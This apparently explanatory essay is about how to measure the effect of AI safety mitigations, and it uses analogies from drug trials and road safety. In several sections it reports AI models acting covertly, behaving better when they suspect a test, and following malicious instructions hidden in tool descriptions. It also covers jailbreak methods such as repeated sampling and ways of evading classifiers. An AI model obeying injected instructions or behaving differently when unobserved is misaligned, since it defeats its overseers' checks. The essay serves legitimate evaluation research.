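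If vaping is 95% less harmful than smoking, it lowers total harm as long as it attracts fewer than 19 people who would otherwise have abstained for every smoker who switches (95 / 5). If it is 80% less harmful, the limit drops to 4 (80 / 20). A smoker who can't quit should switch either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a regulator deciding how freely shops may sell e-cigarettes.

Under the US Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to market a tobacco product as less risky must show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't currently use tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must consider whether users who would otherwise quit will switch to the product instead, and whether non-users will start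 using it. It must also compare the product with approved aids for quitting.

In 2019 the FDA allowed the makers of General Snus, a Swedish oral tobacco, to advertise that using it "instead of cigarettes" puts people at lower risk of several diseases. The approved wording includes the comparison baseline, which is smoking cigarettes.

### A sham control for tool names

*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether security scores depend on the names in the test. The paper didn't evaluate a mitigation, but one of its experiments was structured like a sham-controlled trial. The experiment used MCPTox, a benchmark that hides a malicious instruction in a tool's description and records whether an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) carries it out. The researchers replaced the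 tools' neutral names, such as "qubit" and "stone", with names that openly referred to the threat, and kept the hidden instruction, the task and the scoring the same.

With the threatening names, the attack success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 32.02% to 21.02%. The threatening words may have made the model more cautious, but the new names were also longer, with more parts and different capitalisation. To separate these effects, the researchers added harmless names that matched the threatening ones in length, capitalisation and number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. The harmless names alone lowered the rate by 8.54 points, leaving only 2.46 points for the threatening words.

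The table shows the apparent effect of the threatening names compared with each set of neutral names. The comparison rates for the replacement names follow from the differences the researchers report.

| Comparator | GPT-5-mini: rate under comparator | Absolute fall | Relative fall | Claude Haiku 4.5: rate under comparator | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neutral names | 32.0% | 11.00 points | 34% | 9.0% | 4.11 points | 46% |
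| Other neutral names, not matched in form | 29.4% | 8.37 points | 28% | 7.5% | 2.55 points | 34% |
| Matched neutral names | 23.5% | 2.46 points | 10% | 8.9% | 3.94 points | 44% |

For GPT-5-mini, the apparent effect shrinks from 34% to 10% as the control improves. The 95% interval for the last comparison runs from a fall of 5.58 points to a rise of 0.66, so the threatening words may have had no effect. Two sets of runs with identical inputs differed by 2.1 points, nearly as much as the difference measured in that comparison.

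The rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 9.03% to 4.92%, a larger relative fall than GPT-5-mini's but a much smaller absolute one. The matched neutral names barely changed its rate, so the words themselves may have caused the fall. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference from the matched names was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses at once.

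The matched names affected GPT-5-mini a good deal, so they were not an inert control. Trials of skin drugs have the same complication, because the cream that carries the drug may help patients by itself. ICH points out that comparing the drug with the plain cream still measures the drug's specific effect. If a developer adopted threatening names as a safety measure for GPT-5-mini, the total effect would be 11 points, of which the threatening words would contribute 2.46. The total is enough to decide whether to rename the tools, but explaining why renaming works requires the matched names.

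A good sham can be hard to build. Karamchandani and colleagues also used Agent Security Bench, in which the malicious tools have names such as "DNSPoisoning". Milder names such as "DNSConfiguration" raised the rate at which agents used the malicious tool without refusing, from 36.67% to 48.34% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.85% to 34.06% for Haiku. A real attacker is unlikely to call a tool "DNSPoisoning", so the original names probably make agents look safer than they are. The researchers also tried to design matched neutral names for these tools. They found names of the right form for 30 of 32 tools, but in a blind check only 10 of the 30 still described what the tool did, so they dropped the experiment.

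On a third benchmark, AgentDojo, results that should not have changed prevented a false alarm. When the researchers gave an ordinary tool a threatening name, GPT-4o-mini's success on legitimate tasks that needed the tool fell by 5.36 points, apparently because of the new name. But its success on tasks that did not use the tool rose by 5.24 points. The name can't easily explain that rise, so something else, perhaps a change in the online service that runs the model, may have been shifting results by about as much as the drop.

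### Bundled changes

A new model usually differs from the old one in many ways at once, so comparing the two can't show which change made it safer. OpenAI's work on safe-completion training includes one comparison with this problem and one without it. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead judges the model's answer, rewarding helpfulness within the safety policy and penalising serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

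*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and overall ability, so the researchers trained a second pair that differed only in the type of safety training, using a setup similar to that of the smaller o4-mini.

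| Result | Controlled pair | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that human reviewers rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Fall in answers that they rated clearly unsafe | 33% | 50% |
| Safety on openly malicious prompts, rated by an AI judge | About the same | 10 points higher |
| Safety on 620 prompts about dangerous biology, rated by an AI judge | About the same | Substantially higher |

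The controlled pair supports the claim that the new training reduces clearly unsafe answers by about a third in models of that kind. The larger fall between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking has at least two possible explanations. The training may work better in stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, or GPT-5's other improvements may have helped. Subtracting 33% from 50% would not separate their effects, because the two percentages have different baselines.

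On the malicious and biology prompts, the share of safe answers clearly rose only between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled pair provides no evidence that the new training caused that rise, although the training did make the remaining unsafe answers less severe.

The human reviewers saw the two answers in random order without the models' names, which is a form of blinding. The blinding was probably incomplete, because a flat refusal looks different from an answer that offers safe alternatives. ICH notes the same weakness in drug trials, where patients and doctors can sometimes recognise a drug by its effects.

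OpenAI's announcement of safe-completion training, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, mentions the controlled experiments but shows results only for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which it presents as a "fair comparison". The comparison is fair in that both are reasoning models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. In the system card, OpenAI attributes the fast GPT-5 model's gains over GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice to safe-completion training. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, but OpenAI doesn't attribute those losses to the training in the card. Comparing whole models can't show whether the training caused the gains or the losses.

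People choosing between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking should still look at the product comparison, because they get all the changes together. A rival company deciding whether to copy the training method should look at the controlled pair.

### Layers of defence

The same difficulty arises within a single product that has several safeguards. Suppose a chatbot produces these numbers of failures on a fixed set of prompts:

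| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 100 | 20 |
| With safety training | 10 | 4 |

The filter prevents 80 failures if it is the only safeguard, but only 6 if the model already has safety training. The share of failures it prevents also drops, from 80% to 60%, because the failures left after safety training are harder to catch.

Evaluators often measure a safeguard's contribution by removing it from the complete system and counting failures again, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation. Here, removing the filter raises failures from 4 to 10, and removing the safety training raises them from 4 to 20. By this measure, the safeguards prevent 6 and 16 failures, or 22 in total, although together they prevent 96. The other 74 don't appear in either ablation because either safeguard would have stopped them alone.

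Adding the safeguards one at a time accounts for all 96, but the credit depends on the order. If the filter comes first, it gets credit for 80 and the training for 16. If the training comes first, it gets 90 and the filter gets 6. Averaging over both orders gives 43 for the filter and 53 for the training. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but it would mislead a developer deciding whether to keep paying for the filter. That developer needs the figure of 6, which is what the filter adds when the training is already in place. A developer who fears that a new attack will defeat the safety training should look at the 80, since the filter would then be working alone.

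Medical researchers have designs for both purposes. In a factorial trial, they test two treatments alone and in combination, as in the table. ICH cites a trial which found that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase each independently reduced deaths after a heart attack. In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone starts on the drug and researchers then switch randomly chosen patients to a placebo. ICH warns that stopping a drug can itself make a disease flare up, so the drug may seem to be working when it no longer helps. Switching off a chatbot's filter could mislead in a similar way if users who have learned to disguise their requests keep doing so.

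### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured layers like these in a real system. Constitutional classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons.

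The researchers took a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had paid to attack the system and added the safeguards one at a time:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | |
| Safety training | about 14% | 2 points |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 12 points |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

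The attackers wrote these prompts to get past a system that already had safety training, so the training's near-zero measured effect here is weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary requests. The output classifier's 1.5 points are a minimum because it came last and could stop only what the other safeguards had missed. The first row is low because the attackers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get round the safeguards, so even a model without any safety training gave a harmful answer only about one time in six.

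Another test had a much higher baseline. On jailbreak attempts that the researchers assembled from known and new techniques, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%, a relative reduction of at least 94%. The researchers call the model with the 86% rate unguarded, but it had safety training. It corresponds to the second row of the first table.

The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

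These figures come from a different version than the one that made the headlines. Anthropic's red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A program that refused 44% of requests at random would also block 44% of attacks on the first attempt. The version with the low refusal rate used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. Quoting the 3,000 hours together with the 0.38 points therefore combines results from two different systems.

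Cunningham and colleagues compare later versions with each other. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes coded answers easier to spot. The two-stage system uses a lightweight classifier to decide which conversations a more compute-intensive one should check. The production system replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

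| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals of real traffic | Compute (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The table has no row for an unguarded model, so it can't show how much the production system reduces successful attacks overall. The production system's rate of vulnerabilities is 73% lower than the last generation's, but that figure is based on only 13 events in one system and 1 in the other. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from a 96% reduction to a doubling, and even this interval assumes the attack queries were independent, which they were not.

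The comparison also combines several changes. The last-generation classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers changed the questions and the attackers' rewards partway through. They argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because earlier results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

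The improvement in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the 87% fall from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% they measured for their own version of the last generation, the fall is 32%. Compared with the two-stage system, refusals rose by 39%. The 0.073% is the better baseline for judging the new design, because the 0.38% came from classifiers with a different constitution and different thresholds.

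The claimed 40-fold cut in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the cut is about 29-fold. The increase over an unguarded model is more useful to a company deciding whether to add classifiers at all. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot, as the original version did, the production system would add less than 1%.

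### Weak comparators

Researchers who develop a new method have little incentive to find the strongest version of the old one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, checked how often this distorts results in one field. Standard numerical methods can solve these equations to almost any accuracy, given enough time, so machine learning is useful here only if it is faster at the same accuracy. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, such as a slow numerical method or one set to be far more accurate than the comparison required. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that many negative results go unpublished, which would make the field look even more successful.

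A similar example comes from research on steering methods, which change a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it writes. Many researchers had hoped to steer models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break this activity down into parts that people can interpret. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Comparing steered models only with unsteered ones would not have shown that prompting worked better.

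According to ICH, a trial in which a drug beats an active control shows that the drug works, even if the control's dose was too low, provided the control wasn't harmful. The trial shows that the drug is better than the control only if the researchers gave the control to suitable patients at a suitable dose. Similarly, a filter that beats a badly tuned rival probably reduces harm, but a customer has no reason yet to prefer it to a well-tuned one.

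The simplest serious alternative to a specially trained safety classifier is an ordinary language model instructed to act as one. Sharma and colleagues tested three versions, one with bare instructions, one that reasoned step by step and one with 32 worked examples. The constitutional classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of them, with fewer extra refusals and less computation. For a company choosing a method, this comparison is better evidence than the fall in jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, since almost any competent filter would improve on having none.

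## The test cases and the judge

A developer can pick the right comparator and still report a misleading reduction, because a harm rate also depends on which prompts the testers send, how many tries each prompt gets and who decides that an answer is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates can be compared. An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as having produced harmful behaviour.

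They set two conditions for comparing two rates. It must make sense to compare the quantities the rates estimate, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Such a trial could not show which treatment is better, however many patients it enrolled.

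Four choices determine what an attack success rate measures. The right-hand column gives an example of how each could differ between the two arms of a test.

| Element | What it fixes | How the arms might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which answers count as harmful | One judge counts any compliance, the other only usable instructions |
| Distribution of goals | Which harmful requests, and in what proportions | The old version gets mostly weapons questions, the new one a mixture |
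| Conditions | What attackers know, can change and can spend | The attackers practised only on the old version |
| Aggregation | How several tries become one result per goal | One version gets a single try per goal, the other fifty |

### More tries on one side

Differences in aggregation are easy to miss because both results are called "attack success rate". Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreaking method called generation exploitation in 2023, reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against Meta's Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the established method got one answer per prompt, while the new one got 392, using 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. A scoring model then chose the most harmful-looking answer. In 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time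 has a 98% chance of working at least once.

To measure the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 combinations of settings. About 20% of answers were harmful under nearly all combinations. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to produce a harmful answer, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and with 49 tries, even a prompt with a small chance is likely to succeed at least once.

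They also took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B with the randomness set high. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the elaborate methods probably did no better than sending the same prompt repeatedly.

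Chu and colleagues had tried each of their plain prompts only once, and 31% succeeded on the same model. Anyone who put the 83% in a "before" column and the 31% in an "after" column would report a 63% reduction without having changed the model's safeguards.

### Prompts that aren't harmful

Some of the prompts in that collection were harmless. One, filed under adult content, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's models often failed to follow the policy, based on a success rate above 80% in this category.

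Prompts like these distort the measured reduction in either direction. If both versions of a chatbot rightly answer them, those answers are counted as failures, which inflates both failure rates and makes the mitigation look weaker. If the new version refuses them, the developer gets credit for preventing harm when the chatbot has only become less useful.

A comparison can be unfair even when both versions take the same test. If the developer trained the new version on data that included the test prompts, it may score better only for that reason. Fair comparisons also sometimes require different tests. For example, evaluators measuring toxic speech in Canada need one definition of it but separate procedures for English and French.

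### Selecting prompts that failed

Testers often build a test set from the prompts that a chatbot got wrong. This is a sensible way to find things to fix, but it makes any later version look better, including an unchanged one.

Suppose a chatbot fails 60% of the time on a tenth of prompts and about 4.4% of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4.4%, or about 10%. Testers send 10,000 prompts once each and keep the 1,000 that produced failures.

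| | Difficult prompts | Other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed and kept | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Fail again when the same chatbot reruns them | 360 | about 18 | about 378 |

Every kept prompt failed the first time, because only failing prompts were kept. About 38% fail on the rerun, so the chatbot's failure rate appears to have fallen by 62% although nobody changed the chatbot. Many of the kept prompts had failed the first time only by chance. Of the 400 kept from the easier group, only about 18 fail again.

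Rerunning the old chatbot, instead of using its original 100% failure rate, removes this illusion but leaves another. A second chatbot that also fails on 10% of prompts, but whose failures are unrelated to the old chatbot's, would fail on about 100 of the 1,000 kept prompts. The old chatbot fails on 378 of them, so the second looks 74% better even though the two are equally safe overall. If the testers had collected the second chatbot's failures instead, and those failures were distributed in the same way, the old chatbot would have looked 74% better.

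Requiring several failures before keeping a prompt reduces the effect of luck but doesn't solve this second problem. If the testers kept only prompts that failed three times in a row, nearly all would come from the difficult tenth. The old chatbot would fail on about 60% of them, and the second chatbot would still fail on 10%.

Attacks can be selected in the same way. Suppose red-teamers spend weeks working out jailbreaks against a model without a filter, and the developer then replays the successful ones against the model with the filter. The replay shows that the filter stops attacks made for the unfiltered model, but not how the filter would do against people who had spent the same weeks trying to get past it.

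The remedy is to choose the prompts without looking at either version's results, or to use the failures for repairs and draw a new sample for the comparison. The attackers testing each version should have the same time, tools and pay.

### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the first illusion regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result, the next result tends to be closer to average. Speed cameras are a well-studied example. British authorities chose camera sites partly because of recent collisions there, and the "before" period often included some of the same years.

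*The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed an official evaluation of more than 4,000 sites. For 216 urban sites, other researchers had estimated how many collisions to expect without a camera, using roads with similar traffic, length and junctions.

| Urban sites | Fall in fatal and serious collisions, allowing for the general trend | Also allowing for regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
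| Fixed cameras (52 sites) | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile cameras (164 sites) | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit at the mobile sites. Allsop thought it was probably too large, because the 216 sites were unrepresentative and engineers had chosen camera sites for reasons that didn't apply to the comparison roads, such as a history of speed-related collisions. He estimated that cameras at mobile urban sites cut deaths and serious injuries by 15% to 30%.

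Some road safety partnerships also supplied counts for the three years before the baseline period, which show the problem more directly. Their camera sites had 757 deaths and serious injuries or serious collisions in those years and 910 in the three baseline years. National figures were falling by about 3.5% a year, so without selection the baseline count should have been roughly 681. About a quarter of the 910 was therefore probably due to chance and would have disappeared without a camera.

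*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) compared 771 fixed camera sites in England with places chosen at random on the road network. Without any adjustment, cameras appeared to cut injury collisions by about 34%. The estimate fell to about 18% when the researchers restricted the comparison to places that resembled the camera sites before installation, including in their collision history, and to 14% to 15% after further adjustment. By these estimates, cameras do reduce collisions, but by less than half as much as the unadjusted comparison suggests.

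An AI developer has the same problem as the road authorities if it adds a filter after an unusually bad week, or to whichever of its twenty products gave the most harmful answers last month. Counts from several earlier months would show how far the peak was above the usual level. Better still, the developer could add the filter to a random half of the worst products, since the other half would regress to the mean just as much.

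### Test sets filtered by a model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured what happens in ordinary language tasks when a model is used to select the test questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they used an algorithm to remove questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. They repeated this with 18 adversaries on four sets of questions, and tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

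Filtering with stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, partly because their scores were now so close that a few questions could change the order. A model built on the same base as the adversary did disproportionately badly, much like the first chatbot when it was tested again on its own failures.

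The filtered set also included too many questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most disputed cases. Something similar could easily happen in safety testing, because the prompts a chatbot keeps "failing" may include some where reasonable people disagree about what it should have said. Phang and colleagues don't reject such test sets, and harder questions are useful once every model gets the old ones right. But it is risky to treat a gap between models on these harder questions as a gap in general ability.

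### Hard prompts and real traffic

A set of hard prompts can reveal small differences that are hard to detect in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous request, and the chatbot mishandles 5% of those requests. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about one failure. A set of 1,000 hard prompts on which the chatbot fails 30% of the time would produce 300 failures, which is enough to measure a reduction quite precisely.

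That reduction applies only to the hard set. Return to the chatbot that fails on 60% of a difficult tenth of prompts and on 4.4% of the rest, and add a filter that halves failures on the difficult prompts and does nothing elsewhere. As with the filter that caught only crude requests, the reduction depends on the mix of prompts:

| Share of difficult prompts | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Reduction |
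|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a hard test set) | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 30% |
| 1% | 5% | 4.7% | 6% |

Evaluators who know how common each type of prompt is in real use can test each type separately and weight the results by those proportions. This gives them the precision of a hard set and a figure that applies to users, provided that the hard prompts they test are typical of those users send.

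Samples of real traffic also show which kinds of harm occur more often in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a higher failure rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the crime questions were easier. If both sets of prompts come from real traffic, the difference shows how often the system fails when users ask about each subject. It still doesn't show that the system is inherently weaker on one of them, because users who ask about adult content may ask more skilfully.

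Real traffic is poor evidence of how well a safety measure stops rare, determined attackers, because a random sample may contain none of them and can't include jailbreaks developed after it was taken. A developer worried that one successful attack could cause mass casualties needs results from the hard set and the paid attackers, while one who wants to know how many users got a bad answer last month needs real traffic. OpenAI's 2025 figures on mental-health conversations, discussed later, include both kinds of evidence.

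### The judge's errors

Human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes, and the measured rate mixes those mistakes with the true one. If a judge catches a share *t* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then on average:

Measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different mistakes on each. The measured rates of harmful answers are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those rates would follow if the judge caught 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless ones on the first system, and caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. If the second system were the old version and the first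 the new one, the developer would report a 23% reduction in harmful answers when there was none.

Even a judge with the same error rates with and without the mitigation will distort a relative reduction when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate falls from 8% to 2%, a 75% reduction, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate falls from 11.8% to 6.7%, a reduction of only 43%, because most of the 6.7% is false alarms that the mitigation cannot remove. The absolute reduction is less distorted, at 5.1 points instead of 6.

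Judges treat systems differently in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of answering safely as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge scored their attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so the two judges disagreed about which model was safer.

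A new safety method is especially likely to change the judge's error rate, because it usually changes the style of the answers. A judge that recognises flat refusals may do worse on long, careful answers that leave out the dangerous part. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each type of attack. If people mark a random sample of answers from each arm, the developer can estimate *t* and *f* for that arm and work backwards:

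True rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the two systems above, (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) both give 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the human marking, and the reviewers need to agree on a definition of harm before anyone can call the judge right or wrong.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

An AI judge's verdicts can also depend on trivial features of its instructions. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected answers from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The versions differed in whether they told the judge to assess each claim separately or the answer as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role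 of an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Most of this variation came from the wording. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% under one set of instructions and 33.3% under another with the same structure and the same kind of expert role. Much of the instability came from copyright requests, whose measured rate moved by up to 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Perhaps this is because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate.

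If a developer had scored DeepSeek V3's answers under the strictest judging instructions before a supposed safety upgrade, and the same answers under the most lenient ones afterwards, the measured harmful-response rate would have fallen by 65%. A developer could make this error honestly by reusing an old published score as the baseline after improving the judge.

Using the same instructions on both sides removes that error, but the size of the difference still depends on the wording. Kimi K2.5's rate is 50% lower than DeepSeek V3's under one wording and 75% lower under another. Kimi comes out safer under every version, and differences that large between models remain when the instructions are reworded. But a claim of "75% fewer harmful answers" would be true under only some reasonable instructions. A fixed conversion factor wouldn't help either, since the instructions to assess answers as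 a whole tended to raise DeepSeek's rate and lower MiniMax's.

Developers can address this with little extra work by storing the answers, marking both arms again under several sets of instructions, and publishing the range of reductions along with the exact text of the instructions.

### Mitigations that change behaviour under test

A mitigation can also change the measurement by making a model better at noticing that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, and OpenAI encountered this in their September 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert action, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's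 from 8.7% to 0.3%, relative reductions of about 97%.

The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In further experiments, the researchers found evidence that this awareness lowers the rate of covert action and that removing it raises the rate. They concluded that they couldn't rule out awareness as part of the reason covert action fell.

A made-up case shows how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the measured reduction. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 15% when it doesn't. Before training, it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so its overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15%, or 12.4%. Training raises suspicion to 80% of runs and changes nothing else. The overall rate falls to 4.6%, an apparent reduction of 63%. In real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, it still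 acts covertly 15% of the time, as it did before training.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the fall in o3's rate awareness could explain. If the training had only increased suspicion, o3 would still act covertly in at least 13% of the runs in which it suspected nothing. For the overall rate to be 0.4%, those runs could make up no more than about 3% of the total, so o3 would have to be suspicious in nearly every run for awareness alone to explain the whole fall. Much lower levels of awareness could explain part of it, and the remaining rate in real use might be well above 0.4%.

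Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test may not be enough, because a model can process test and deployment prompts differently without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with probes of their internal activity. In every model, a probe could tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that separates the two, but not that the models act on it.

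Researchers have tried to measure the effect of awareness of being tested by steering models with a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to it. This changes both how often models mention being tested and their safety-related behaviour. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), such results are ambiguous because the pattern may overlap with the ones that produce refusals. If it does, steering would change refusals directly rather than through awareness.

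Another approach is to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares its test scenarios with records of models doing real deployment tasks. It counts how often models mention testing unprompted and measures how well they can tell the two kinds of record apart when asked. It also distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A request to look for security holes, for example, might seem like a test wherever it occurs. If such requests are as common in real use as in the evaluation, they will cause about as much suspicion in both, and the measured rate can still be a fair guide to real use. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking file system would occur only in the test, so any reduction in harm that depends on it would disappear once the model is released.

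## Dose and response

A dose-response curve shows how often an outcome occurs at each level of whatever drives it, such as how many people fall ill at each concentration of a pollutant. Two kinds of dose affect how often an AI system gives harmful answers. One is the pressure on the system, which includes the number of attempts an attacker makes, the attacker's skill and computing power, and the length of the conversation. The other is the strength of the mitigation, such as how strictly the developer sets a filter's threshold. A percentage reduction in harmful answers applies to the pressure and mitigation strength at which it was measured, and it can be very different at other levels.

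How much harm changes with dose depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve is linear, every unit of dose adds the same amount of harm, so halving the dose halves the harm. If it has a threshold, harm stays near zero until the dose reaches a certain level. This would be true of a chatbot that stops following its safety instructions once a conversation passes a certain length, and halving conversation length would help only if it brought conversations below that point. A saturating curve rises steeply and then levels off, so halving a high dose makes little difference.

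### Repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

Success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Now suppose a mitigation cuts *p* from 0.5 to 0.05.

| Attempts | Success without mitigation | Success with mitigation | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
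|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 90% | 45 points |
| 4 | 93.8% | 18.5% | 80% | 75 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 60% | 60 points |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 78.5% | 21% | 21 points |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.6 points |

The mitigation makes every attempt one-tenth as likely to succeed, even the hundredth. The relative reduction in the chance of at least one success still shrinks with more attempts, because that chance soon nears 100% without the mitigation and keeps rising towards 100% with it. The absolute reduction grows at first, peaks at four attempts and then shrinks too.

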